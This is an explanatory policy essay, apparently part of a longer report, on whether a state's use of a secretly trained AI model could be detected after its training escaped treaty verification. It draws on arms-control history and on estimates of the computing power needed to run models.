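# Detecting the use of a secretly trained AI model when its training was missed

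## What a covert model is and why its use might give it away

A covert model is an AI model that a state trains in breach of an international agreement and does not declare to the other parties. Much of the work on policing limits on AI focuses on training-stage detection, which means catching such a model while the state is still training it. But a model is of no use to its owner until somebody runs it, and running it on a large scale takes chips, power and people. Other states may therefore get a later chance to discover the violation through use-stage detection, which looks for signs that the model is running or for the effects of its work.

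Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size. One of them secretly buys several thousand AI chips through front companies, installs them in a disused factory and runs them for four months. The other state's analysts see the site in satellite images but take it for a metalworks, and no insider reports it. The first state now has a more capable model than the agreement allows, and its government wants a return on the expense, perhaps stolen secrets or faster weapons research. The monitors have missed the training, so the remaining question is whether they can detect the model's use.

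Both the case and the treaty are hypothetical. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement in force that limits AI training. Their talks in 2026 produced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no means of verification or enforcement for either (War on the Rocks, 2026). On 3 December, White House officials discussed an AI accord with its signatories, but it concerns internal controls and outside audits at American companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

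Treaties have been proposed, though, and the factory would violate either of these two. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and restricting hazardous research, while leaving today's safe applications alone. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2026) works through a more modest agreement to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation.

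### Training a model, storing it and running it

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. A computer turns the input (such as a question or a piece of software) into numbers, combines them with the weights through a great many multiplications and additions, and turns the result into text or some other output.

Training is the process that sets the model's weights. The computer processes an enormous amount of data, compares the model's output with the output the developers want, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but the total computation used for inference keeps growing with use after training has ended.

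Storing a model's weights takes very little hardware. A trillion weights at one byte each come to one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A state could train a model, copy it onto such a drive, shut down every machine used to train it, and keep the model indefinitely.

Frontier training and inference run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Ten thousand chips that are each half as fast as an H100 amount to 5,000 H100e. Calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. At its peak, an H100 does roughly 10^15 of these a second in the number format common in training.

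Suppose the factory holds 5,000 H100e and runs for 120 days (about 10^7 seconds) at 40% of its chips' peak speed. The total is 5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10^7, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of that year's most powerful systems at around 10^25 FLOP.

Specialists also think monitoring becomes practical at about this scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND and built around six layers of verification, calls AI development or deployment large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and describes such work as an industrial undertaking that costs billions of dollars. It also notes that frontier development was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and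 that a practical threshold might be that high. By that measure, the factory is a small violation, and perhaps a dated one. But if a treaty froze training at an earlier level, even a dated frontier model would be illegal and potentially valuable.

Baker and colleagues apply the same threshold to running models as to training them. Their methods mostly can't check anything below that threshold.

### What it means to verify an agreement

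Wasil and colleagues define verification as the ability to detect non-compliance with an agreement. They want the warning to come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage in AI development, and they want it to be reliable, meaning that a violation is very likely to set it off. Verification can cover a model's use as well as its training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the properties of a training run and a system's uses at inference time among the things one party might attest to another. Baker and colleagues treat punishment as separate from verification, so somebody still has to penalise or stop a violator after verification identifies it.

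The distinction between declared and undeclared sites comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, the first author of the RAND-led paper, describes how states report the amount and location of all nuclear material in their territory. International inspectors then check those reports on site by measuring material, comparing building layouts with the plans and keeping the sites under surveillance. Finding a secret facility is a separate task because inspectors have no report to check.

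In AI, a declared data centre is a computing site that a state has reported to the other parties and opened to agreed monitoring. An undeclared one is neither reported nor open. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on this distinction. At declared sites, monitors must confirm that models and outputs were produced as the state claims and have the properties the rules require. They must also establish that all computation at known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

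The factory defeats the last of these checks. Once the state has its model, however, it can either run the model in the factory or carry the drive to a declared data centre and try to pass the work off as something permitted.

Wasil and colleagues sort monitoring methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspect. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the suspect's permission. Location trackers and activity reports built into chips need rules that bind the hardware makers. National technical means need no consent. In arms control, the term refers to a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and the interception of signals, but Wasil and colleagues also use it for tip-offs from insiders, estimates of electricity consumption, customs records and the tracing of payments.

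Finding a hidden site depends at first mostly on national technical means, since inspectors need an address. A state can counter each method in known ways. It can put the machines underground, place them next to a power plant that accounts for the electricity, or pump the waste heat into a large body of water. It can also pay through shell companies, use older or home-made chips, and keep the staff small. Wasil and colleagues also warn that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations. They present the methods as overlapping, so that one can catch what another misses. An evader would have to defeat all of them at once, which is much harder than defeating any one.

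Researchers differ on how likely a training run is to escape notice. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which deals with training spread over many sites, concludes that the methods it describes, if all were in place under an agreement, would make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep the operation secret. Baker and colleagues are generally hopeful about verification, but they expect that both the security features in chips and the devices attached to them will remain open to circumvention until substantial research is done. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise says that the mechanisms it discusses vary in maturity. A well-built regime is more likely to catch a secret training run than to miss it, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will, and an early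 regime would probably have only some of the tools.

### The case for catching the model in use

Even if a model's training was missed, its use might be detected, because a state must run the model to break codes, design missiles or gain any other advantage from it. The model can fit on a drive in a shirt pocket, but gaining an advantage that matters between great powers presumably takes a lot of computation. One brilliant answer seldom changes the balance between two countries, though the equivalent of a hundred thousand extra engineers working around the clock for two years might.

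Work on that scale has a deployment footprint: the chips, power, buildings, people and network traffic needed to run the model. Somebody must also test the weapon, enter the foreign network or sell the cheaper goods, and other states' satellites, spies, customs officers and security companies may notice. The state could stay hidden by using its model sparingly, but then it would gain little for the risk it took in training it. A training run is over in months, whereas a state that wants a lasting lead must keep using the model, so its rivals can keep looking.

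There is a structural point in favour of this argument too. Baker and colleagues observe that a regime is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator picks the route on which it is least likely to be caught. That is true of alternatives, such as hiding chips in a mountain or misusing them in a declared data centre. Training and use are not alternatives. A violator who wants an advantage has to get through the one and then the other, so even a mediocre chance of detection during use adds something to whatever chance there was during training. (How much it adds depends on whether the two chances are independent. If the same blind spot covers both, the addition may be close to nothing.)

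If the argument holds, it also matters for deterrence, because a government has less reason to train a forbidden model if it expects to be exposed as soon as it benefits from it. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a game-theoretic study of states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), finds that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating by itself. Deterring a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first requires detection. A second chance to detect cheating would also let states rely somewhat less on monitoring training. That would be useful because, as the War on the Rocks essay on declared training runs warns, each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information.

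The argument that using a covert model might give it away depends on "activity that others can see", which covers two kinds of evidence. Rivals might find physical signs of the operation, such as a heavy power line into a factory that ships no goods. Or they might notice effects, such as a run of unusually successful break-ins, and infer the cause. Effects are weaker evidence because talented people or a permitted model could have produced them, and a government that wants to accuse its rival of breaking a treaty needs to rule those out.

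### Four reasons for doubt

The site that trained the model may be large enough to run it. If so, the state can use the model without putting up a new building, adding a power line or buying more chips, and monitors who mistook the site for a metalworks would see nothing new. Whether the site is large enough depends on how much work the state wants the model to do.

Using a model may also come to require less computation, since engineers keep finding ways to reduce the amount needed per answer. Distillation, which trains a smaller or more efficient model on the outputs of a stronger one, may reduce it further. Baker and colleagues concede that it is "not clear" that a frontier model must run at scale to be dangerous. They think small deployments could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors, and would involve too few people for whistleblowers and interviews to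 be reliable. On-chip security features and network taps might still detect these deployments, but only on chips that carry such devices, and the chips in the factory presumably don't.

A declared data centre full of lawful scientific computing is a good place to hide the use of an unlawful model, particularly if monitors see only totals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an essay on checking AI chips between states that distrust each other, says that coarse figures, such as the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough to guard against covert development or deployment. Testing the AI products that a country sells wouldn't help much either, because the organisation that built a model can run it internally, with no outside customers. Baker and colleagues would expect to find cyber attacks and unsafe research in this internal use.

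Finally, discovery may come too late. The response window is the time between the first use of a covert model and the point at which its advantage can no longer be countered. Arms controllers have traditionally judged verification adequate only if it leaves time for an effective response. RAND finds that verification becomes less effective as rivals come to believe that AGI is near, because less time remains to punish a cheat. That result concerns the race to build AGI, but the problem seems worse for a model that already exists. If the model could give its owner a decisive lead in three months, a method that reliably exposes it in six would show who broke the treaty, but too late to prevent that lead.

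## Weapons whose production was missed and whose deployment or use was seen

Governments have often missed a weapon's production and discovered the weapon later, when its owner deployed it, tested it or used it on people. For this reason, negotiators have designed some arms control agreements to count the weapons a state has made ready to fire. Counting every weapon it has made would require searching its factories and warehouses.

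### Counting launchers instead of missiles

The best-known example comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that capped the number of launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines) for their longest-range missiles. They also pledged not to build new silos for intercontinental missiles or "significantly" enlarge old ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

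Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would let the other's inspectors in. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research before the signing into ways to verify limits without access to the other side's territory. The negotiators settled on national technical means, mainly satellites, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that each side agreed not to interfere with the other's verification efforts.

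Silos suit this kind of monitoring because they are large, concrete-lined holes that take many months to build and cannot be moved, so analysts can count them in one year's images and check them again in the next. Stored missiles are harder to monitor because they fit in ordinary-looking sheds. The agreement did not limit stored missiles, which was tolerable because an intercontinental missile of that period was of little use without a launcher. The cap on launchers limited how many missiles a state could fire at short notice, however many it had in storage.

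However, both states were learning to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. Either could then multiply its firepower without building a new silo, and the count would miss the increase. Counting what a state deploys works only while the number deployed is a fair measure of what the state can do.

### Cuba, 1962

Ten years before SALT, launch sites had also revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. No treaty forbade those missiles, and the United States already knew that the Soviet Union made them. But American intelligence missed the shipment of missiles, warheads and almost 43,000 troops across the Atlantic.

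On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for medium-range Soviet missiles in Cuba. The first nuclear warheads had arrived ten days earlier, according to Soviet military documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University. The same documents show that the Soviet missile division could fire from all 24 of its launchers by 27 October, about two weeks after the photographs. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, the navy blocked further shipments, and Moscow agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. Kennedy had enough time to respond only because the crews still had to finish the sites and could not hide them while they worked.

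American intelligence never found the warheads. Planners assumed that warheads for the medium-range missiles had arrived, but they did not assume the same for short-range ("tactical") weapons. The Soviet force had another 98 warheads for these: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for a rocket called the Luna and 6 bombs for aircraft. A cargo ship took them off the island on 1 December, more than a month after the most dangerous phase of the crisis had ended, and nobody in Washington knew what it was carrying.

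Analysts misinterpreted adequate photographs. American planes had photographed the Luna launchers by 25 October, but a Luna could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and analysts discounted the nuclear possibility. They also mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional coastal-defence type and never located the storage bunkers. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet envoy, assured Fidel Castro that it was "practically impossible to find the warheads" even with inspectors on the ground.

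The American government learned about the tactical warheads in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, described them at a conference in Havana. By then, more than 29 years after the crisis, it was too late to do anything about them. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in 1962, said afterwards that the United States and the Soviet Union had been much closer to nuclear conflict than anyone had realised (Los Angeles Times, *Small Missiles Heightened Peril in 1962 Cuban Crisis*, 1992).

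Sources still disagree about how close the Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba came to being used. The Council on Foreign Relations states that Soviet commanders on the island could fire them without permission or launch codes from Moscow. The National Security Archive agrees that the commanders were physically able to fire but reports considerable debate about their authority, and it publishes a cable of 27 October that forbade them to fire without orders. On either account, an American invasion would have faced weapons that its planners had dismissed.

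### Nerve agents in Syria and England

Chemical weapons need no silos, and a dangerous quantity fits in a small container, but their use leaves victims and residues. In 2014 Syria gave up its declared stock under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on possession and use. On 4 April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed about 100 people and injured at least 200 more in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun.

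The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) contains the fullest account of how investigators traced the sarin. The Mechanism had a United Nations mandate to identify the perpetrators of such attacks. The tracing began with samples of methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF) that the OPCW had kept while removing Syria's stock. Chemists combine DF with an alcohol to make sarin. Some by-products of making DF carry over into the sarin, so they can link a finished weapon to its ingredients.

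All five samples of Syrian DF contained an impurity called phosphorus hexafluoride, and so did samples from Khan Shaykhun. Laboratory tests showed that the impurity formed when chemists made DF with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that is hard to handle, but not when they used another common reagent. It didn't form during long storage, and distillation didn't remove it. Two of the Syrian samples contained a second impurity, and sarin made from DF with that impurity had two more by-products that were also found in Khan Shaykhun. The Mechanism concluded that the DF used to make the Khan Shaykhun sarin very likely came from Syria's original stock. If so, inspectors had missed material that somebody kept back from destruction.

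That finding concerned only the ingredient. To identify the attacker, the Mechanism relied mainly on the shape of the crater, remnants of the bomb, authenticated video, and evidence that a Syrian aircraft was nearby. However, investigators never visited the town, somebody had filled the crater with concrete, and hospital records listed 57 patients as admitted before the attack. The Mechanism judged that these irregularities did not undermine its conclusion and said it was confident that Syria was responsible, which Syria denied.

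Three days after the attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2017), without waiting for the investigation, which took almost seven months. The strike punished the use of sarin but did not help find anything else Syria might have kept.

An OPCW team later found that the Syrian air force had also released sarin before the Khan Shaykhun attack, at the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. The team published that finding in April 2020, three years after the attacks. It took that long partly because the Mechanism's mandate ended in November 2017 and the team that replaced it began work only in June 2019, as the team's report for the OPCW (2020) explains.

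A poisoning in England exposed a similar gap between what a state had declared and what it held. On 27 September 2017, the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 metric tons of its declared chemical weapons. On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal, his daughter and a police officer in Salisbury. Britain identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a family of poisons that the Soviet Union had developed in secret.

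A British government draft, *Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, refers to information that Russia had produced and stocked small quantities of Novichoks within the previous decade. It gives no date for that information, so British intelligence may have known of the stock before the attack. The inspectors who certified the destruction of Russia's declared stock, however, had no reason to come across the Novichoks.

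The poisonings quickly revealed this stock. An OPCW team took blood and environmental samples in March, and on 12 April the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The public summary names no country of origin. Impurities had linked the sarin used in Khan Shaykhun to Syria's stock, but this agent had almost none. Britain's case against Russia also depended on what Britain already knew about Novichoks. SIPRI notes that much of the public knowledge about them came from people who had worked in the Soviet programme, such as the chemist Vil Mirzayanov.

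In a large diplomatic response, 28 countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats, according to *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025) by 5 Essex Chambers, a group of barristers who took part in the later public inquiry. Russia denied involvement. The expulsions didn't remove the rest of the poison, even in England. Four months after the attack, Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle fatally poisoned a local woman, Dawn Sturgess.

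Laboratories found the same chemical in the bottle, at a concentration of 97–98%. The OPCW explained that they could not tell whether it came from the same batch as the Salisbury poison, because the bottle's storage conditions were unknown and the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture. The public inquiry, drawing on wider evidence, concluded in December 2025 that the two most likely came from the same batch, and that the poison was made in Russia, according to Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*.

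### A Russian missile tested in two ways

Flight tests can expose a weapon before anyone deploys it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing such a missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, and started testing it later that decade.

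According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia tested the 9M729 missile in two ways, each of which looked permissible by itself. The treaty let a state test a missile of forbidden range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile elsewhere, such as on a ship. Russia first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, which gave it further cover.

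So American monitors probably saw forbidden activity for years before they understood it. Washington raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and declared a violation in 2014. At the time, the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that the decision had taken six years either because intelligence analysts disagreed or because early flights covered less than 500 kilometres. The second explanation fits poorly with the later official account, in which the long flights came first. More likely, analysts needed time to show that the missile fired from the fixed launcher was the same type as the one on the truck.

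Proving the violation in public was difficult too. Russia denied it and pressed for details, which American officials saw as an attempt to learn how they had detected it. The United States gave Moscow the coordinates of tests and the names of companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until Washington published its designation in late 2017, and then claimed that its range was legal.

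By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Detection had come several years before deployment but did not prevent it, because no step the United States was willing to take persuaded Russia to stop.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's biological weapons stayed hidden for longer and became known without anyone firing one. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons but has no inspectors. Over the following years it greatly expanded its programme, partly behind an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

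Western intelligence had suspicions, and it got one large clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Even though people had died, Western scientists disagreed for more than a decade about whether to believe that explanation, because anthrax also occurs naturally and the Soviet government controlled the hospitals and the site. In the early 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to work in the city and showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

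People who left the programme revealed its scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, when the expanded programme had been running for about fifteen years. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's account allowed Britain and the United States to put specific questions to Mikhail Gorbachev and to obtain visits to some sites. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. However, British and American inspectors never gained access to Russia's main military biological sites, so they could not establish that all the work had stopped.

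### Violations that nobody discovered

These cases are well known because the weapons eventually came to light, so they don't show how often hidden weapons are detected. If ten states secretly made a forbidden weapon and later used it, and their rivals noticed in six cases, historians would know of only those six. The detection rate would appear to be 100% instead of 60%, and nobody could correct it without knowing about the other four.

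The tactical warheads in Cuba suggest what the missing cases might look like. They were there during the missile crisis, while the United States was watching the island closely, and would probably still be unknown if Soviet veterans hadn't described them a few weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. Much of the evidence about the biological programme came out around the same time. If a government stays in power and keeps its archives closed, such evidence might never come out.

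Some of the cases missing from the record would be evidence that monitoring works. A government that considered cheating but gave up the idea because it expected satellites or defectors to expose it would also leave no violation to record. The known cases show that deployment, testing and use can reveal a weapon after its production was missed. They can't show how likely this is, let alone how likely it would be with AI.

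### What a model shares with these weapons

While its weights are in storage, a covert model has few of the features that gave these weapons away, and it has only some of them when it is running.

| What helped expose the weapon | Stored weights | A model running at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Large objects at fixed sites (Cuba) | Absent | Present, though the site may look like any other data centre |
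| Outdoor testing (9M729) | Absent | Absent for the model; possible for a weapon it helps design |
| Victims (Syria, Salisbury) | Absent | Present for some hostile uses, such as cyber attacks |
| Samples for laboratories (Syria, Salisbury) | Absent, unless somebody obtains a copy | Present if outsiders can obtain its outputs |
| People who know (Soviet biological weapons) | Present | Present, and probably more numerous |

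A data centre is more like a Luna launcher than a missile silo. American analysts could see the Luna launcher but not its warhead, and the same launcher could carry a nuclear or a conventional one. Similarly, the same chips can run a permitted model one day and a forbidden one the next. Finding an undeclared data centre would matter whatever it was running, because the data centre may itself break the agreement. But a picture of a declared data centre shows only that it could run a covert model.

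The comparison with laboratory samples is limited. Suppose a covert model writes software for a cyber attack, and the victims recover a copy. Investigators might find patterns in the code that suggest a machine wrote it, but to trace it to a particular model they would want a reference sample. The OPCW had reference samples when it analysed the sarin because Syria had declared its stock. Monitors would have none from a covert model, although a declared model from the same developer might be similar enough to help. The owner could also have engineers rewrite the code before using it, which would remove some of the evidence, as the nerve agent's purity did in Salisbury.

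Tests of a model are also harder to detect than tests of a missile. Russia had to fly the 9M729 to know that it worked, and other states can track a missile in flight. A developer can test a model indoors on problems with known answers. If the model designs a missile, somebody still has to fly it, but the flight would reveal the missile and not the model. Victims are not a dependable source of evidence either. A government that uses its model for research has no victims, and one that uses it to steal secrets will try to keep the victims from noticing, as the Allies did when they read enemy ciphers in the Second World War.

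Of the five cases, the biological programme is probably the closest to a secretly trained AI model, because a laboratory can grow more of a microbe from a small sample kept in a freezer. Software is even easier to reproduce. An exact copy takes minutes to make and needs no assembly line, raw materials or skilled staff, so a state that has trained one model can make a hundred copies with no second production run for monitors to detect.

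Copying also makes it harder to verify that a state has given up a model after the model is discovered. In November 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles on the decks of the ships taking them home, and OPCW inspectors could watch declared chemical weapons being destroyed. A state caught with a covert model could delete it in front of inspectors and keep another copy hidden. Its rivals could not count the copies, but they could try to monitor or remove the chips needed to run them. The SALT negotiators took a similar approach when they counted silos rather than stored missiles.

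## How much computing power it takes to use a model

Whether chip monitoring would expose a covert model depends on how many chips the state needs to do a useful amount of work with the model, and above all on whether it needs more than it already has from training.

### The cost of a token

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. To write one token, the computer multiplies each weight it uses by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so a model that uses N weights needs about 2N operations per token.

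Training takes about three times as many. After the model has predicted a token, the computer works backwards through the calculation to find how much each weight contributed to the error, which costs about twice as much as the prediction did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the standard factor of six in this way: two operations per weight, times three. For a model trained on D tokens:

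- training ≈ 6 × N × D operations
- generation ≈ 2 × N operations per token

N counts only the weights a model uses for a given token, known as active parameters. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which hold a large number of weights in separate groups and use only a few groups for each token. The formulas also leave out attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that attention made up about 2% of the operations in the main training of one recent model. Attention's share grows as the text gets longer.

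### A worked example

Suppose a state trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, 1.5 times as many as the factory's run in the opening example. If the state has 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (40% of its peak), the training takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

The state then runs the model on the same chips. Each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. If each chip performs 10^14 useful operations a second in this work, a quarter of its rate in training, the cluster generates 5 million tokens a second. That is enough for 100,000 parallel streams (separate conversations or tasks) at 50 tokens a second each, which is much faster than people read.

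A larger model slows training and use in the same proportion, so the ratio between their speeds doesn't depend on the model's size. In this example, the cluster processed 6.7 million tokens a second during training and generates 5 million a second afterwards. A state that can train a model on tens of trillions of tokens in three months will therefore usually be able to generate millions of tokens a second afterwards, unless generation is much less efficient than the example assumes.

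### Why generation is less efficient

During training, the computer has the whole text in advance and can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights from memory. When a model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the computer has to read the weights from memory again for every token.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) treats the time per token as the time to read the weights or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. If a server with eight H100s runs the model above for one user, with every weight active and stored in one byte, it has to read 100 gigabytes of weights for each token. Each chip reads about 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the eight together need almost 4 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes them 0.025 milliseconds, so they could do about 150 times as much of it in the time they spend reading.

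Operators make up most of this loss by batching, which means writing the next token for many users each time the chips read the weights. With 150 users on that server, the two times would be equal. But the chips must also read a stored record of the text so far, separately for each user. For Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights of which 32 billion are active, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts this record at roughly 265 megabytes per user when the text is about 8,500 tokens long. Reading the records of a few thousand users would add more data than reading the weights.

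Generating text faster also uses chips less efficiently. Erdil explains that chips sharing the work on a model have to keep exchanging results, and that an operator who wants each user's text to arrive quickly often has to use smaller batches. Newer designs lose less efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that compressed records and mixtures of experts, run in large batches, bring generation closer to being limited by arithmetic.

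### How the example compares with measurements

The training figure of 40% is realistic but on the high side. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. Two reports from 2026 give about half that. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a peak of 31% in a phase that used up to 512 chips. Beam's training reached 21% in steady running on newer Nvidia chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

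At 18–21%, the example's training run would last 165 to 193 days instead of 87. Monitors would have about twice as long to find the site, but the chips' capacity to run the model afterwards would be the same. A state in a hurry might instead buy twice as many chips to finish on time, which would also give it twice the capacity for running the model.

Measurements of generation vary much more. Several are of V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that have 37 billion active parameters. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,282 tokens a second from each server of eight H100s, or about 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. This excludes the separate servers that process users' inputs. The makers of vLLM, a program for running models, report 2,200 tokens a second per chip on the H200, a version of the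 H100 with more memory. That is 1.6 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

The figures for DeepSeek's own service are more complete because they include the chips that read inputs. The service wrote 168 billion tokens in a day, at 20–22 tokens a second per user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's account, gives an average of about 1,800 chips. These were H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The service therefore did about 0.8 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip to write text, close to the example's 10^14.

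But those users received their text at less than half the speed in the example. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports tests from February 2026 in which an H100 produced up to 1,376 tokens a second, again about 10^14 operations. When each user had to receive 50 tokens a second, the figure fell to 74. The fall seems too steep to come from speed alone, and the software and the length of the inputs probably matter too. (SemiAnalysis prices "total tokens", so its counts may include tokens that the model read, which would make the output lower still.)

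The table applies these figures to the example. It assumes that a model with 100 billion active parameters writes proportionately fewer tokens than the smaller models measured. This is only roughly true, because memory traffic also depends on the inactive weights. Epoch AI's figure is an estimate for racks of 72 newer Nvidia chips, adjusted to fit tests on smaller systems. The table counts each newer chip as two and a half H100s.

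| Basis | Tokens a second from 10,000 H100e | Tokens a second per stream | Streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 5 million | 50 | 100,000 |
| Epoch AI, newer racks | 7 million | at least 35 | up to 200,000 |
| DeepSeek's service | 4 million | 20–22 | about 190,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 430,000 | 30 | about 14,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 270,000 | 50 | about 5,500 |

A total of 5 million tokens a second is reasonable for 10,000 H100s, but running 100,000 streams at 50 tokens a second each is optimistic unless the chips are newer. A state with no customers may accept slower streams, since if a research task takes two days instead of one, it can run more tasks side by side.

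Long inputs could cause a larger drop in the output of the example's cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens and 500 million at 128,000. The same forty-fold drop would reduce the cluster's output to 125,000 tokens a second. Models that work on large codebases often receive inputs of that length.

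### The training cluster can run the model

The chips that trained a covert model can also run it at considerable scale. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes this point about ordinary AI companies, citing an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run "millions" of copies. Frontier companies have far more than 10,000 chips, so the estimate is broadly in line with the example.

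Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 5 million tokens a second, the example's cluster would do as much work as 18,000 to 180,000 people working around the clock. At SemiAnalysis's rate for 50 tokens a second per user, the range would be about 1,000 to 10,000 people. These figures apply only to tasks that the model can do at all. Epoch AI is also very unsure of its own total for OpenAI, which is 7 million workers with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

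In the opening section's example, a state gains an edge from AI that does the work of a hundred thousand extra engineers around the clock. The training cluster could run that AI without any new chips under favourable assumptions, but under unfavourable ones the state would need at least ten times as many chips, and rivals would have a second large construction project to look for.

A state can rely on this only to a limited extent. It has to keep the chips, which it couldn't do if it had borrowed them for three months from a declared data centre. It may also want the cluster for training a successor. OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and running models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and a state that did the same would have only about half its capacity to run the model. The cluster also has to stay on for as long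 as the state uses the model, so rivals can keep looking for it.

But the state can break up the cluster after training. Training works best with all the chips in one place, while each copy of a finished model can run separately. For this reason, Ord expects growing use of inference to make frontier AI harder to track through the largest data centres. LMSYS got its results from 96 chips in 12 linked servers. Ten thousand H100s would make about a hundred clusters of that size, each drawing around 100 kilowatts. Baker and colleagues would still count these as one large cluster, because their definition includes chips in many locations under a single owner, but monitors would first have to find the smaller clusters.

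### Scales of use in 2026

Reported uses of AI give some idea of what a state might want from a covert model. The smallest use needs only enough memory to hold the weights. That takes two H100s for the example's model and one eight-chip server for a model as large as Kimi K2.6.

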